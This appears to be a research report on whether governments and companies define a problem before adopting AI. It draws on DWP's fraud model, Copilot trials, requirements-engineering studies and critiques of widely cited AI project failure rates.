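DWP's estimate of this fraud fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem. But DWP later told MPs in a letter that the model by itself had saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff went on to reject. DWP says that its improved controls as a whole prevented far more fraud.

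The model therefore saved less than £1.7 million a year. Trendall's publication asked whether that covered the cost of building and running it. DWP did not say, but a spokesperson said the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk". Even an accurate model can save little if simpler controls have already stopped most of the fraud. DWP had a clear problem with a sum of money attached, but total fraud was a poor measure of the model because several controls changed at about the same time.

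The model that produced the savings also burdened honest claimants. It referred foreign nationals for checks more often than British nationals, although staff were equally likely to reject the requests it referred from each group. It also referred claimants aged 35 and over more often than younger ones, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

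Los Angeles County is trying to measure a similar programme properly. In 2019 researchers showed that linked public records could identify residents at high risk of becoming homeless. The county launched a pilot the next year that uses a predictive model to find such people and offer them help, according to California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (2025). Financial assistance averages $6,469 per household (Los Angeles County, 2025). Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* reports that 335 people who enrolled in 2022 and early 2023 were 71% less likely to enter a shelter than 1,285 eligible people who did not enrol.

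People who accept help may differ from those who don't, so this figure could be far too high or too low. The county has since begun a randomised trial and expects results in 2027. Even a good result would mainly show that the help works. To find out what the model adds, the county would have to compare it with another way of choosing whom to help, such as referrals from social workers.

### Systems that governments cancelled

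In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the US had paused or cancelled. Officials often doubted that the system worked, and court cases, press investigations and civil society campaigns also contributed to the decisions. These reasons concern what a system did once it existed, so they are little help in judging whether it started from a problem. The list also leaves out systems that agencies dropped quietly.

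Defining a problem clearly does not protect people if the objective leaves out the harm a system might do. In 2013 Michigan introduced a model to find fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues recount that it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. The state knew it wanted to reduce fraud, but it also needed a limit on false accusations, much as the housing association's director needed a condition about tenants who give up on the phone.

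Governments sometimes stop an AI project before it does any harm. The blog post *DWP AI* describes two prototypes that DWP halted. A-cubed summarised rules and policy for staff who advise jobseekers, and Aigent was meant to speed up decisions on a disability benefit. Both had a fairly clear purpose. The public learned about them only through freedom of information requests. Stopping a weak prototype is good practice, and the National Audit Office tells departments to expect failures. But it also wants them to share what they learned, and other departments can't avoid the same mistake if nobody publishes the reasons.

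### Assistants for the whole workforce

Departments have tested general office assistants on a much larger scale than any of these systems. They chose a product first, usually Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions inside office software. Then they measured how staff used it. The National Audit Office describes Copilot as the main approved AI tool in UK central government.

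Australia ran one of the first big government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, with about 7,600 staff at more than 60 agencies between January and June 2024. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency reported in its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) that 69% of surveyed staff thought the tool helped them work faster, but only about a third used it every day.

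The UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. An announcement on Microsoft's website equates this to nearly two weeks a year each, or giving 1,130 people a full year back. The arithmetic is about right, since someone who works 225 days a year would save about 13 days, and 20,000 people would save about 260,000 days. However, these annual figures assume that staff estimated their savings correctly and used all the saved time well.

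Over the same three months, the Department for Business and Trade ran a pilot with 1,000 licences. Most licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random, and about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data. The evaluators asked people how much time they saved and checked the estimates by watching some of them do set tasks. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) reported that users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without the tool. Users also wrote better emails, but hardly any faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately, although staff had reported in their diaries that they saved time on data analysis. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity.

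These results conflict partly because the trials measured different things. People who see a draft appear in ten seconds may forget the time they spend correcting it. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade also used the tool only 1.14 times each working day on average, so each use would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach 26 minutes a day. That is plausible for summarising a long report but not for drafting an email. Civil servants in the larger trial may well have used it more. Even so, the smaller pilot is better evidence about the tasks it timed, because the evaluators could compare staff with colleagues who worked without the tool.

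DWP (2026) published another evaluation in January to inform its decisions about investment, training and policy. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that 3,549 staff took part from October 2024 to March 2025 and saved an average of 19 minutes a day. Of them, 73% reported better work and 65% felt more fulfilled. The participants worked mainly in central offices, so the result can't be applied to the staff who deal with claimants, whose work relates most directly to any problem the public would notice.

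The National Audit Office doubts that time savings of either 19 or 26 minutes turn into money. Faster drafting doesn't speed up a decision that then waits a week for approval. A few minutes saved on each of several tasks rarely add up to a usable block of time. A department also can't cut posts when every employee has 4% more time. It would have to decide what it wanted from the time, and the trials began without that decision. Satisfied staff are a benefit too, but a department should probably compare the licences with other ways of making staff happier.

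In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that claims about AI productivity were already shaping government policy and spending, and called for more rigorous evidence (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

Problem-first projects can have this weakness too. The government's *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription* starts from the problem that probation officers in England and Wales spend a lot of time writing notes, which leaves them less time to work with offenders. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) shows that its transcription tool summarised more than 1.2 million probation meetings between October 2025 and July 2026. This figure measures use, not time saved. The ministry used a model to forecast the effect on workloads, and Solicitor News'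 *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* (2026) reports an assumed saving of ten minutes a meeting. Over 1.2 million meetings, that would come to 200,000 hours, whereas a saving of four minutes would come to 80,000. The ministry could find out which is closer by timing a few hundred officers with and without the tool.

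## How companies define problems for AI projects

Companies rarely have to publish their reasons for using AI, so outsiders can't check their paperwork as they can a government's. Most of the evidence comes from what people who build AI systems tell researchers about their work, a few studies inside firms, and companies' own announcements.

### Who handles the requirements

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 188 people from 25 countries who build systems with machine learning. They responded between January and April 2022, just before generative AI spread through companies. They rated understanding the problem and its requirements as both the most important and the most complex of seven project stages.

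Few companies had a specialist handle requirements. When asked who dealt with them, 56% of respondents named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers (they could name more than one role). About 17% said that nobody documented the requirements. Those who did document them most often used a notebook (37%), an interactive document for writing and running code. A manager who doesn't program is unlikely to open one, so the person who asked for a system may never see what the team thinks it should do.

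When asked which tasks were hardest, 67% of respondents chose managing customers' expectations, 57% chose matching the requirements to the data, and only 29% chose gathering and analysing requirements. Yet when they described their difficulties in their own words, they complained most about unclear goals and not understanding the problem or the business. They also said that customers and experts lacked the time to help. Perhaps interviews are easy to hold, and the difficulty is that the people being interviewed haven't decided what they want.

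Alves and colleagues give margins of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too narrow for about 170 answers per question. The usual formula gives about 5 points either side of the 11% and 6 either side of the 17%. The formula also assumes a random sample, but the respondents came through partner companies and social media, mostly in Europe and South America. The survey is good enough to show that specialists were rare and that a noticeable minority wrote nothing down.

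Interviews with people who build AI agents provide more recent evidence, although they can't update the percentages. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners and concluded that teams scope the need, build the agent, watch how it behaves, revise its requirements and repeat, rather than fixing the requirements at the start. Suppose an insurer wants an agent to answer questions about open claims, and a trial version gives a customer a made-up payment date. The team then requires the agent to give a date only if the claims system holds one, and turns the incident into a test. After several rounds, the specification consists largely of tests like this.

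Cannavale and colleagues showed their account to six of the interviewees, who recognised their own work in it. But they recruited only people who took part in requirements work, so they would have missed any team that did none. Everyone they interviewed was also already building an agent. The cycle is a sensible way to work out how an agent should behave, but it starts too late to show whether the insurer needed one. A team can also revise a requirement until the agent meets it, much as the data scientists at CarCorp kept changing what they predicted.

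Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that teams find requirements by talking to people. A practitioner quoted in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) described the routine: "We have to ask them, create a requirement, and then confirm." *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a review of research, describes a company chatbot for personnel questions. After the chatbot had been chosen as the tool, researchers interviewed six employees about what would make them trust it. They also held a two-day workshop with five AI experts, and turned the employees' worries into requirements and then into design decisions. The review concludes that researchers still need to study how teams decide whose needs count and how those people reach agreement.

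### Who has the idea

Somebody picks the project before a team writes requirements. For *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran four online workshops with 15 American practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of AI innovation. Each group acted as colleagues at an invented education company and considered six ideas, including a system for grading teachers and a storytelling app for children. Participants rated the ideas alone, compared ratings and placed each idea on a chart of risk against benefit. At the end, the researchers asked participants how the exercise differed from their real jobs.

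Most participants said they had no part in deciding what new products their organisation should make, though they helped choose small improvements to existing ones. The few who helped choose new products said they used scoring systems such as RICE, which multiplies an idea's reach, impact and the team's confidence in it, then divides by the effort. An idea that would reach 2,000 customers, with an impact of 1, 50% confidence and four months' work, scores 2,000 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 250. Such scores can rank ideas, but a team can calculate them without identifying an existing problem. Board members and investors often overrode the choice in favour of ambitious ideas that followed the market. At startups, the main consideration was whether the team could build something within days.

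Jung and colleagues ask whether one-off ideas from managers drive AI innovation, but their sample was too small and one-sided to answer the question. Seven of the 15 participants were user-experience designers or engineers, and only one was a product manager. Executives may compare dozens of ideas in meetings that designers never attend. Still, participants in all four groups complained that managers overestimate benefits and underestimate technical risks, and some felt that their company wanted AI for its own sake. At the very least, the people doing the work often don't hear a reason that convinces them.

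According to earlier research that Jung and colleagues cite, people rate a design more generously when they see no alternative, so it matters whether managers consider ideas one at a time. In the workshops, people compared six ideas, and all four groups rated the teacher-grading system and a camera system for catching exam cheats as high-risk and low-benefit. They agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking who would receive them. For instance, automatic essay marking would help teachers, but schools would pay for it.

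Participants also tried to improve ideas instead of just choosing among them, almost always by changing the customer or the business plan and leaving the technology alone. One suggested selling the essay marker as a tool for exam preparation. This is tool-first thinking on a small scale, and the workshop materials may have encouraged it. The card describing each idea had spaces for who pays, who uses the system, whom it affects, what it does and what data it needs, but none for the problem. None of the 15 questions on the rating sheet asked whether something other than AI would do the job. Participants did often compare ideas with the present situation, pointing out that students already ask ChatGPT for help with programming and that school career counsellors often give students only limited insights.

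### From a goal to a pilot

*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) follows a project at FinTech, the paper's name for a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees. The researchers interviewed 15 people and watched two teams at work between October 2025 and March 2026. Their study clearly shows the order of decisions in the project.

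FinTech first set a goal of adopting AI and increasing automation by building AI into its existing products. It then created a temporary team of seven, including two data scientists, a designer and a prompt engineer (someone who writes instructions for language models). Managers gave the team what one called a "very broad assignment" and funded it one year at a time. The project under study was an AI system to read documents and partly automate the handling of insurance cases. FinTech chose it because the solution might suit similar cases elsewhere and the area had fewer regulatory constraints than others. The team then studied the work, ran experiments, built a proof of concept and began designing a first version. The plan was to hand the result to the permanent team that ran the case-handling software.

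FinTech had several chances to define the problem it wanted solved. Managers could have set a goal for the work, such as settling simple cases in two days instead of six, and left the means open, but their goal already included AI. They could also have compared the company's slowest or most error-prone processes before choosing one. The stated reasons for choosing this project were sensible for an experiment, but they would apply equally well to a process that nobody saw as a problem. Participants said that much of the early work went into understanding what to build, so the team was thinking about the problem by then. But they were asking what kind of AI system would suit these documents, and a team set up to build AI had little reason to recommend a solution without it, such as a shorter form.

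The last opportunity came when the permanent team of about ten people had to take over the system. The innovation team had worked on the project full-time, but it was not on the permanent team's roadmap, and they had to fit it around other duties. If they had proposed the problem themselves, they would presumably have planned time to solve it.

The separation let the innovation team work without waiting for others, and one member said that its "innovation curve" would flatten if it had to maintain what it built. But a team that never maintains its systems doesn't have to deal with the results of a poor choice, and Gill found that several expert systems of the 1980s fell out of use when their developers handed them over. Handover was also harder because FinTech's data scientists wrote in Python while its systems ran on Java. An earlier AI system that its developers considered finished had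 to wait while people translated it. A manager credited the team's success partly to its freedom, but Stray and colleagues stopped collecting data before the handover, so nobody can yet say whether the system will make case handling faster.

FinTech is one company, and it gave its team more time to explore than the startups in Jung's workshops had. Still, its managers settled on AI before anyone asked about the work, as did managers at the energy company that took in two AI researchers.

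### How many projects stop for want of a purpose

If companies often start AI projects without a problem to solve, some should later discover that they can't say what a project is for. Several 2026 surveys seem to show this, but companies that sell to the AI market paid for most of the surveys.

SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software for connecting applications and data, gives "unclear business value" as the reason. A day later, a headline by Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, said that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over "unclear goals". It was probably about the same survey. However, a project can have a clear goal and still have unclear value. The housing association's chatbot was meant to settle calls, but nobody knew its value until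 somebody compared it with text messages. Only "unclear goals" would be direct evidence that companies had adopted AI without first defining a problem.

The 54% is also a share of companies rather than projects. If 100 companies each ran ten projects and 54 of them dropped one, the headline would be correct even though 946 of the 1,000 projects continued. In the same survey, 85% said they were ready to use agents on a larger scale, and a company could say this after dropping one or two projects.

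Jitterbit, another seller of integration software, got a very different answer. For *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed more than 1,500 businesses on Jitterbit's behalf. More than three-quarters reported moderate or high value from AI automation, and only 2.5% reported failure or a negative return. Both surveys could be accurate, since a company can abandon a few weak projects and be pleased with the rest. Respondents may also define failure differently. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, surveyed 2,050 business and technology leaders in ten countries with the research firm Omdia (Snowflake, 2026). Executives expected about 41% of the agent projects they sponsor to fail over the next three years. Snowflake's *From Pilot to Profit* describes abandoned pilots as "iterations, not failures", and a company that counts them that way could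 report almost no failures.

Sponsors of research on AI projects tend to explain success or failure in ways that match what they sell. Iron Mountain, which stores and manages companies' records, found that 86% of companies had delayed or cancelled AI projects because of concerns about data. *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) quotes Iron Mountain's regional head as saying that the technology and the use cases are not the problem. Pega, which sells software for running business processes, found that companies succeed with agents if they start by rethinking their business processes, according to Computer Weekly's *Enterprises that succeed in agentic AI start by ‘reimagining’ business process* (2026). Pega's finding supports starting with the work, but Pega has a commercial interest in it, and successful companies may describe how they began more flatteringly.

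Hale (2026) described a survey in which most bosses said that more money alone wouldn't solve their difficulties, the biggest of which were data and "misaligned priorities". Misaligned priorities could mean that nobody had agreed on a problem, or that two teams had different roadmaps, as at FinTech. To find out how many projects lack an objective, a survey would have to ask each respondent for the objective of one randomly chosen project and the date when somebody wrote it down.

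### Engineers from the vendor

Where customers have not studied their own work, vendors have started to do some of it for them. A *forward-deployed engineer* works for the vendor inside the customer's organisation. According to *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), these engineers take responsibility for discovery, technical design, implementation and delivery. At an insurer, for example, an engineer would first sit with claims handlers to learn where delays arise and which systems and rules she has to respect. She would then agree with managers on what the new system should do, write the code, connect it to the insurer's software and repair it when it breaks. The State of AI's *Enterprise Strategy* traces the role to Palantir, a data company that has sent engineers into government agencies, banks and hospitals for more than a decade. It adds that the engineers' stay is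 tied to a business metric, which gives the customer a reason to name one.

Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* reports that four technology providers committed roughly $9 billion between 4 May and 15 July 2026 to placing their engineers with customers. OpenAI's Deployment Company accounts for $4 billion of this, and a venture between Anthropic and several investment firms for $1.5 billion. In October, Anthropic also committed $100 million to training 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027. Vendors would be unlikely to spend this much if customers could easily work out for themselves where the models help.

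Anthropic's engineers, for example, worked inside FIS, which supplies software to banks, to build an agent that helps detect money laundering. The State of AI reports that banks including Bank of Montreal are due to receive it. Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, so the problem existed long before the agent. To learn how many more cases investigators will catch with the agent, and how many innocent customers they will trouble, the banks would have to compare it with their present systems.

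*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* uses the records of a finished project to study whether AI agents could do the engineer's job. The engineer delivered a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries, and the records include the discussions of requirements, the log of experiments and the delivered model. But the customer was another part of the engineer's own organisation, and an outsider would probably take longer to learn how a company works.

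One of the main complaints in the 2022 survey was that the customer's experts have no time. An engineer on site could ease this problem because she can watch the experts instead of waiting for a meeting. But she works for the seller, so she is less likely to recommend a solution without AI, such as the housing association's text messages. Gergely reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will hire new engineers of this kind into separate companies, whose staff probably won't receive shares in the AI developer itself. He regards this as a drawback for the engineers, but it might slightly weaken their personal incentive to push a particular model. Even so, OpenAI owns most of its Deployment Company and controls it.

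A customer could get most of the benefit and avoid some of the bias by doing the discovery first, with its own staff or a consultant who sells no software. It could then invite a vendor's engineers to bid for the part that needs AI.

### Writing the announcement first

Some product teams write a product's announcement before they build it. Two former Amazon executives, Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, describe that company's version, the best known, in *Working Backwards* (2021). A team writes a press release of about a page, as if for launch day, describing the customer, the customer's problem and how the product solves it. The team adds a list of frequently asked questions. Some are questions customers might ask, and others are ones colleagues should ask, such as what the product will cost to make and which parts nobody yet knows how to build. Senior managers read the document in silence at the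 start of a meeting and then question it. The team rewrites it, often many times, and most proposals never get past this stage.

The method makes it hard to hide that a project has no objective. If the insurer writes in its draft that "customers now hear within two days whether we will pay", the team has an objective and can ask whether AI is the best way to reach it. If the only news in the draft is that the insurer has launched an AI agent, customers have no reason to care, and the managers will probably notice this after only a few days of writing.

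Bryar and Carr give the Kindle, Amazon's electronic reader, as an early example. The team had been working with spreadsheets and slides about the business. Writing the press release led them to think about what readers would want, such as a screen that was pleasant to read, an easy way to buy books and a large selection. This is the recollection of people who worked at Amazon and admire the method, and the Kindle was not an AI project. Amazon also made mistakes while using the method. It launched the Fire Phone in 2014 and within months took a charge of $170 million, mainly for that phone.

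An imaginary press release has no baseline, and a team can tailor it to fit a tool, just as it can tailor a problem statement. The exercise works better if the team has to interview a few real customers first and include a question about the best alternative without AI.

### Approval in stages

Larger companies often release money for new products in stages, a practice that the management researcher Robert Cooper named "stage-gate". At each gate, managers decide whether to continue, change or stop the project before they pay for the next stage. For an AI project, the gates might look like this:

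1. Before any building, the team presents the problem, the baseline and the options, including one without AI.
2. After a trial on past cases, it shows whether the AI can do the task.
3. After a pilot with real users, it shows whether the work has improved on the baseline.
4. Before wider use, somebody agrees to own the system and pay for running it.

Screening ideas before piloting them can save a lot of money. Suppose a company has 30 ideas and each pilot costs £100,000. Piloting them all would cost £3 million. If the company instead spends £2,000 studying each problem, builds a £15,000 prototype for each of the ten most promising and pilots only three, it spends £60,000 + £150,000 + £300,000 = £510,000. It may reject a good idea early, but the £2.49 million it saves could cover several such mistakes.

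In practice, companies tend to weaken the first gate. Practitioners in Jung's workshops said that technical feasibility, cost, user acceptance and ethics came up at different points in development instead of together at the start. An investor could overrule product managers even after they had scored the options. FinTech's yearly funding for its team was a kind of gate, but it limited spending on the team without requiring a separate decision about each project's purpose.

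Johnson & Johnson, the healthcare company, screened its AI projects strictly only after many were under way. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that employees had pursued nearly 900 generative AI projects, and that 10–15% of them produced about 80% of the value. The only estimate of that value is the company's own. The company stopped projects that were redundant or didn't work, and moved oversight from a central board to departments such as research and supply chain, whose staff know the work better. Running so many projects may have been a reasonable way to find the good ones, if the others cost little. But requiring each project to name a problem at the start might have removed the duplicates before anyone built them.

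In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It reported that customers settled their questions in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as they had been with human staff. Klarna had an objective, a baseline and a measure of quality, and most approval boards would have accepted the project. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

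An average satisfaction score can hide this kind of decline. If 90 customers ask when a payment is due and 10 dispute a charge, the assistant can please the 90, fail the 10 and still score well. Klarna's announcement gave one score for all chats, but a gate would have needed a separate score for disputes.

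## What AI project failures and software studies show about requirements

People who recommend starting with the problem often say that 80% of AI projects fail, or 95% of pilots, usually because nobody defined the problem. Studies of ordinary software are a better source of evidence, because researchers have spent decades studying whether clear requirements lead to better results.

### Where the 80% came from

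The most cited source is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), from the American research institute RAND. James Ryseff and two colleagues interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers who had built AI systems, about 50 in industry and the rest at universities. They grouped the industry interviewees' explanations for failure into five causes: mistakes by leaders, poor data, engineers' enthusiasm for new technology, weak infrastructure, and problems that AI could not yet solve.

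RAND's researchers wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects, but they did not measure the failure rate themselves. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* made clear that RAND was citing other research. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credited the figure to RAND's own work and compared AI projects with technology startups instead of other IT projects.

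Similar figures were already circulating. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022), a profile of Arijit Sengupta, who runs the AI software company Aible, mentions recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%, but doesn't name the surveys. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) cites others. The technology site VentureBeat had reported, in an article about a conference panel, that 87% of data science projects never reach production, and Gartner had forecast that 80% of analytics insights would fail to deliver business outcomes by 2022. Even if all these figures were sound, they would not confirm one another, because a model that never reaches production is different from an insight that changes nothing. None of the figures traces back to a count of actual projects.

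Sengupta's company looks at a customer's data first and then explains what is realistic. He told Kahn that people who are asked what they want "ask for the flying car from Back to the Future". He sells the software for this approach, so he has an interest in recommending it, but his advice shows how easily people can use a high failure rate to support starting with either what a company wants or the data it has.

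### What the practitioners told RAND

The interviews are more useful for showing how projects go wrong. According to the long quotations in *AI Apocalypse*, an article on a site for software developers, RAND's researchers concluded that misunderstandings about a project's "intent and purpose" were the most common reason for failure. ITPro repeats their example of business leaders who ask for an algorithm to set a price. The leaders want the price that earns the most profit, but the data scientists may assume they want the one that sells the most items.

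Suppose an item costs a shop £8. At £10 the shop sells 100 and makes £200 profit, while at £12 it sells 60 and makes £240. A model trained to maximise sales will recommend £10 and look successful by that measure. These leaders had a problem in mind, but the people building the model understood it differently. A rule that every project must start from a problem would not have helped unless somebody had also checked that both sides understood the problem the same way.

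Other interviewees described something closer to a tool-first project. One said managers sometimes told his teams to apply AI to data when simple if-then rules could have captured its few dominant patterns. Engineers also chose new techniques because they wanted to use them. RAND's researchers called chasing the latest advances "one of the most frequent pathways to failure" and advised leaders to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year.

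However, "leadership-driven" failures include much more than an undefined problem. Leaders also expected too much after seeing sales demonstrations, underestimated how long it takes to clean data, and moved teams to new priorities before the work was finished. A company can define its problem clearly and still make any of these mistakes.

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of the interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have tilted the results towards blaming leaders. Engineers receive vague instructions but may not see the meetings in which managers reject other ideas. Executives asked the same question might well have complained that engineers never learned the business.

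### How the 84% changed

About 84% of RAND's industry interviewees (about 42 of some 50 people) named leadership as the main reason that AI projects fail. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) first reports this correctly as a share of interviewees, but three sections later, in its advice to executives, misstates it as "84% of failures".

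*Why 84% of AI projects fail* (Vyborov, 2025) attributes to RAND the finding that 84% of failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". But its title and its ending, which contrasts "the 84% who fail" with the 10% who succeed, treat 84% as the failure rate. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* also attributes an 84% figure to RAND, but there it is the share of business leaders who expect AI to have a significant impact.

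The share of interviewees who name a cause can be very different from the share of failures it caused. Suppose 50 engineers have each seen ten failed projects. For 42 of them, leaders caused four of the ten failures and three other causes led to two each, so all 42 name leadership as the main cause. For the other eight engineers, leaders caused only one of the ten. Leadership then caused 176 of the 500 failures, or 35%, although 84% of the engineers named it as the main cause.

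### The 95% figure

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They worked with NANDA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

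*The GenAI Divide* reported that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. The other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out in February 2026. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

Challapally and colleagues also describe the 5% in several ways. In their summary, 95% of organisations get "zero return", and 5% of pilots extract millions in value. A note under the chart defines a successful tool as one that users or executives said had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators, and there they report assessing returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saves each employee ten minutes a week could meet the appendix's definition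 but not the one under the chart.

The numbers are also very small. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, 5% is two or three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. His corrected figure of a quarter is no more certain, since three successes among ten organisations are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 65%. That figure also measures organisations rather than pilots, so a company with one success in six pilots counts as a success.

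Fortune (2025) publicised the finding in August and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, far more than Challapally and colleagues reported. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the report was hard to obtain because readers had to fill in a form first. Wiblin added that the report recommends the kind of agent technology its four authors were developing or selling, and names NANDA as part of the answer. Challapally and colleagues did acknowledge several weaknesses, including that organisations defined success differently and that six months may be too short.

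A November article in Fortune (2025) used Challapally and colleagues' report to introduce a list of seven mistakes in adopting AI. Its remedy for the first was to agree on the problem and the expected return at the start. This is reasonable advice, but the report gives it little support. Challapally and colleagues blamed failed projects on tools that did not learn from feedback or fit into daily work, and the barrier their respondents rated highest was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. The best buyers, they wrote, "no longer wait for perfect use cases". Many of the strongest projects started from the tool, with employees who already used ChatGPT or Claude for their own work and could see where it would help. But the best buyers also judged suppliers by business results, so they had objectives by the time they bought anything.

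### The missing comparison

Even accurate failure rates would not show that defining a problem prevents failure. That depends on how often successful projects skip the step too. Here is an invented set of 150 projects:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defined the problem | 70 | 35 | 67% |
| Somebody defined the problem | 30 | 15 | 67% |

Seventy percent of the failures and 70% of the successes lacked a defined problem, so projects failed at the same rate with or without one. A researcher who studied only the failures might still conclude that lacking a defined problem caused them. If only 10 of the 50 successes had lacked one, the failure rate would have been 88% without a defined problem and 43% with one, and the data would have supported that conclusion. The failures are the same in both cases, so studying them alone cannot show whether the conclusion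 is right.

RAND's researchers asked only about failures, so they have no data on successes, and their account of the failures relies on engineers' memories. Challapally and colleagues heard about both successes and failures. They asked executives whether their organisation had identified specific uses for generative AI, but did not publish separate results for those who said yes and those who said no. They found that tools bought from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. They warned that organisations which choose partners may differ in other ways, and the same caution would apply to organisations that write down their problems.

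*Asking the Right Questions* (2026), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, also draws on failed projects. In it, Johan Bos-Beijer and Mehran Hojati argue that teams on most failed analytics projects skipped conversations about the problem, the people involved and the working conditions. One of their three examples, a retailer's personalisation project, fits this claim well, because it failed when executives could not agree on what "personalisation" meant. But Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand had a clear purpose, and it struggled because clinics had older cameras, poor lighting and unreliable internet connections. A lender's model for predicting defaults also had a clear purpose and outperformed the existing models, but it stalled after the actuaries objected and the executive who had backed it left. Because all three projects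 failed, they can't show how often a retailer with an equally vague idea succeeds anyway.

Projects that start by looking for problems can also fail. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, describes companies that hire engineers to explore their operations, talk to employees, find inefficiencies and build AI systems to fix them. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies these projects, says many still fail or deliver less than promised. He suspects that something goes wrong in the early contact between developers and other staff.

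### Requirements in ordinary software

Kamata and Tamai (2007), in *How Does Requirements Quality Relate to Project Success or Failure?*, studied 32 projects at one Japanese company, where a quality assurance team had scored each requirements document section by section, following a standard IEEE outline. They compared the scores with whether the projects had finished on time and within budget.

A few sections accounted for most of the difference. The opening section, which explains the software's purpose and general context, tended to be detailed in projects that went normally and thin in those that went over budget. Projects were especially likely to overrun when the opening was thin but the descriptions of functions were detailed. For example, a housing association might write ten pages on what a chatbot's buttons do and one line on why tenants ring.

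This is the most direct support in the software literature for stating the purpose first, but it covers only 32 projects at one company, and the company did not randomly choose which ones got a good opening section. Capable managers or easy projects could explain both the clear purpose and staying within budget.

In *An Empirical Study of the Complex Relationships between Requirements Engineering Processes and Other Processes*, Damian and Chisan (2006) followed a large project at an Australian software centre of the computer company Unisys for 30 months, while the centre improved how it handled requirements. Engineers began breaking features into smaller parts, analysing them in groups drawn from different departments, and testing the product against the written requirements. Staff reported more realistic plans, fewer uncontrolled additions to the product, less rework and better quality.

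Damian and Chisan could trace how one change led to another. For example, a team that has broken a feature into parts can estimate its cost, and is then better able to refuse an extra feature late in the schedule. But they had no similar project without the new process for comparison, and the centre was improving other practices at the same time. They also thought much of the benefit came from departments working together. If so, an analyst who wrote equally good documents alone might have achieved less.

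The *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* surveys cover many more companies, though in less depth. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents chose the problems that troubled them most from a prepared list. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements (48%), followed by poor communication with the customer (41%). A third chose requirements that kept changing. Of the 109 respondents who chose incomplete or hidden requirements, 43 said that these had caused a project to fail.

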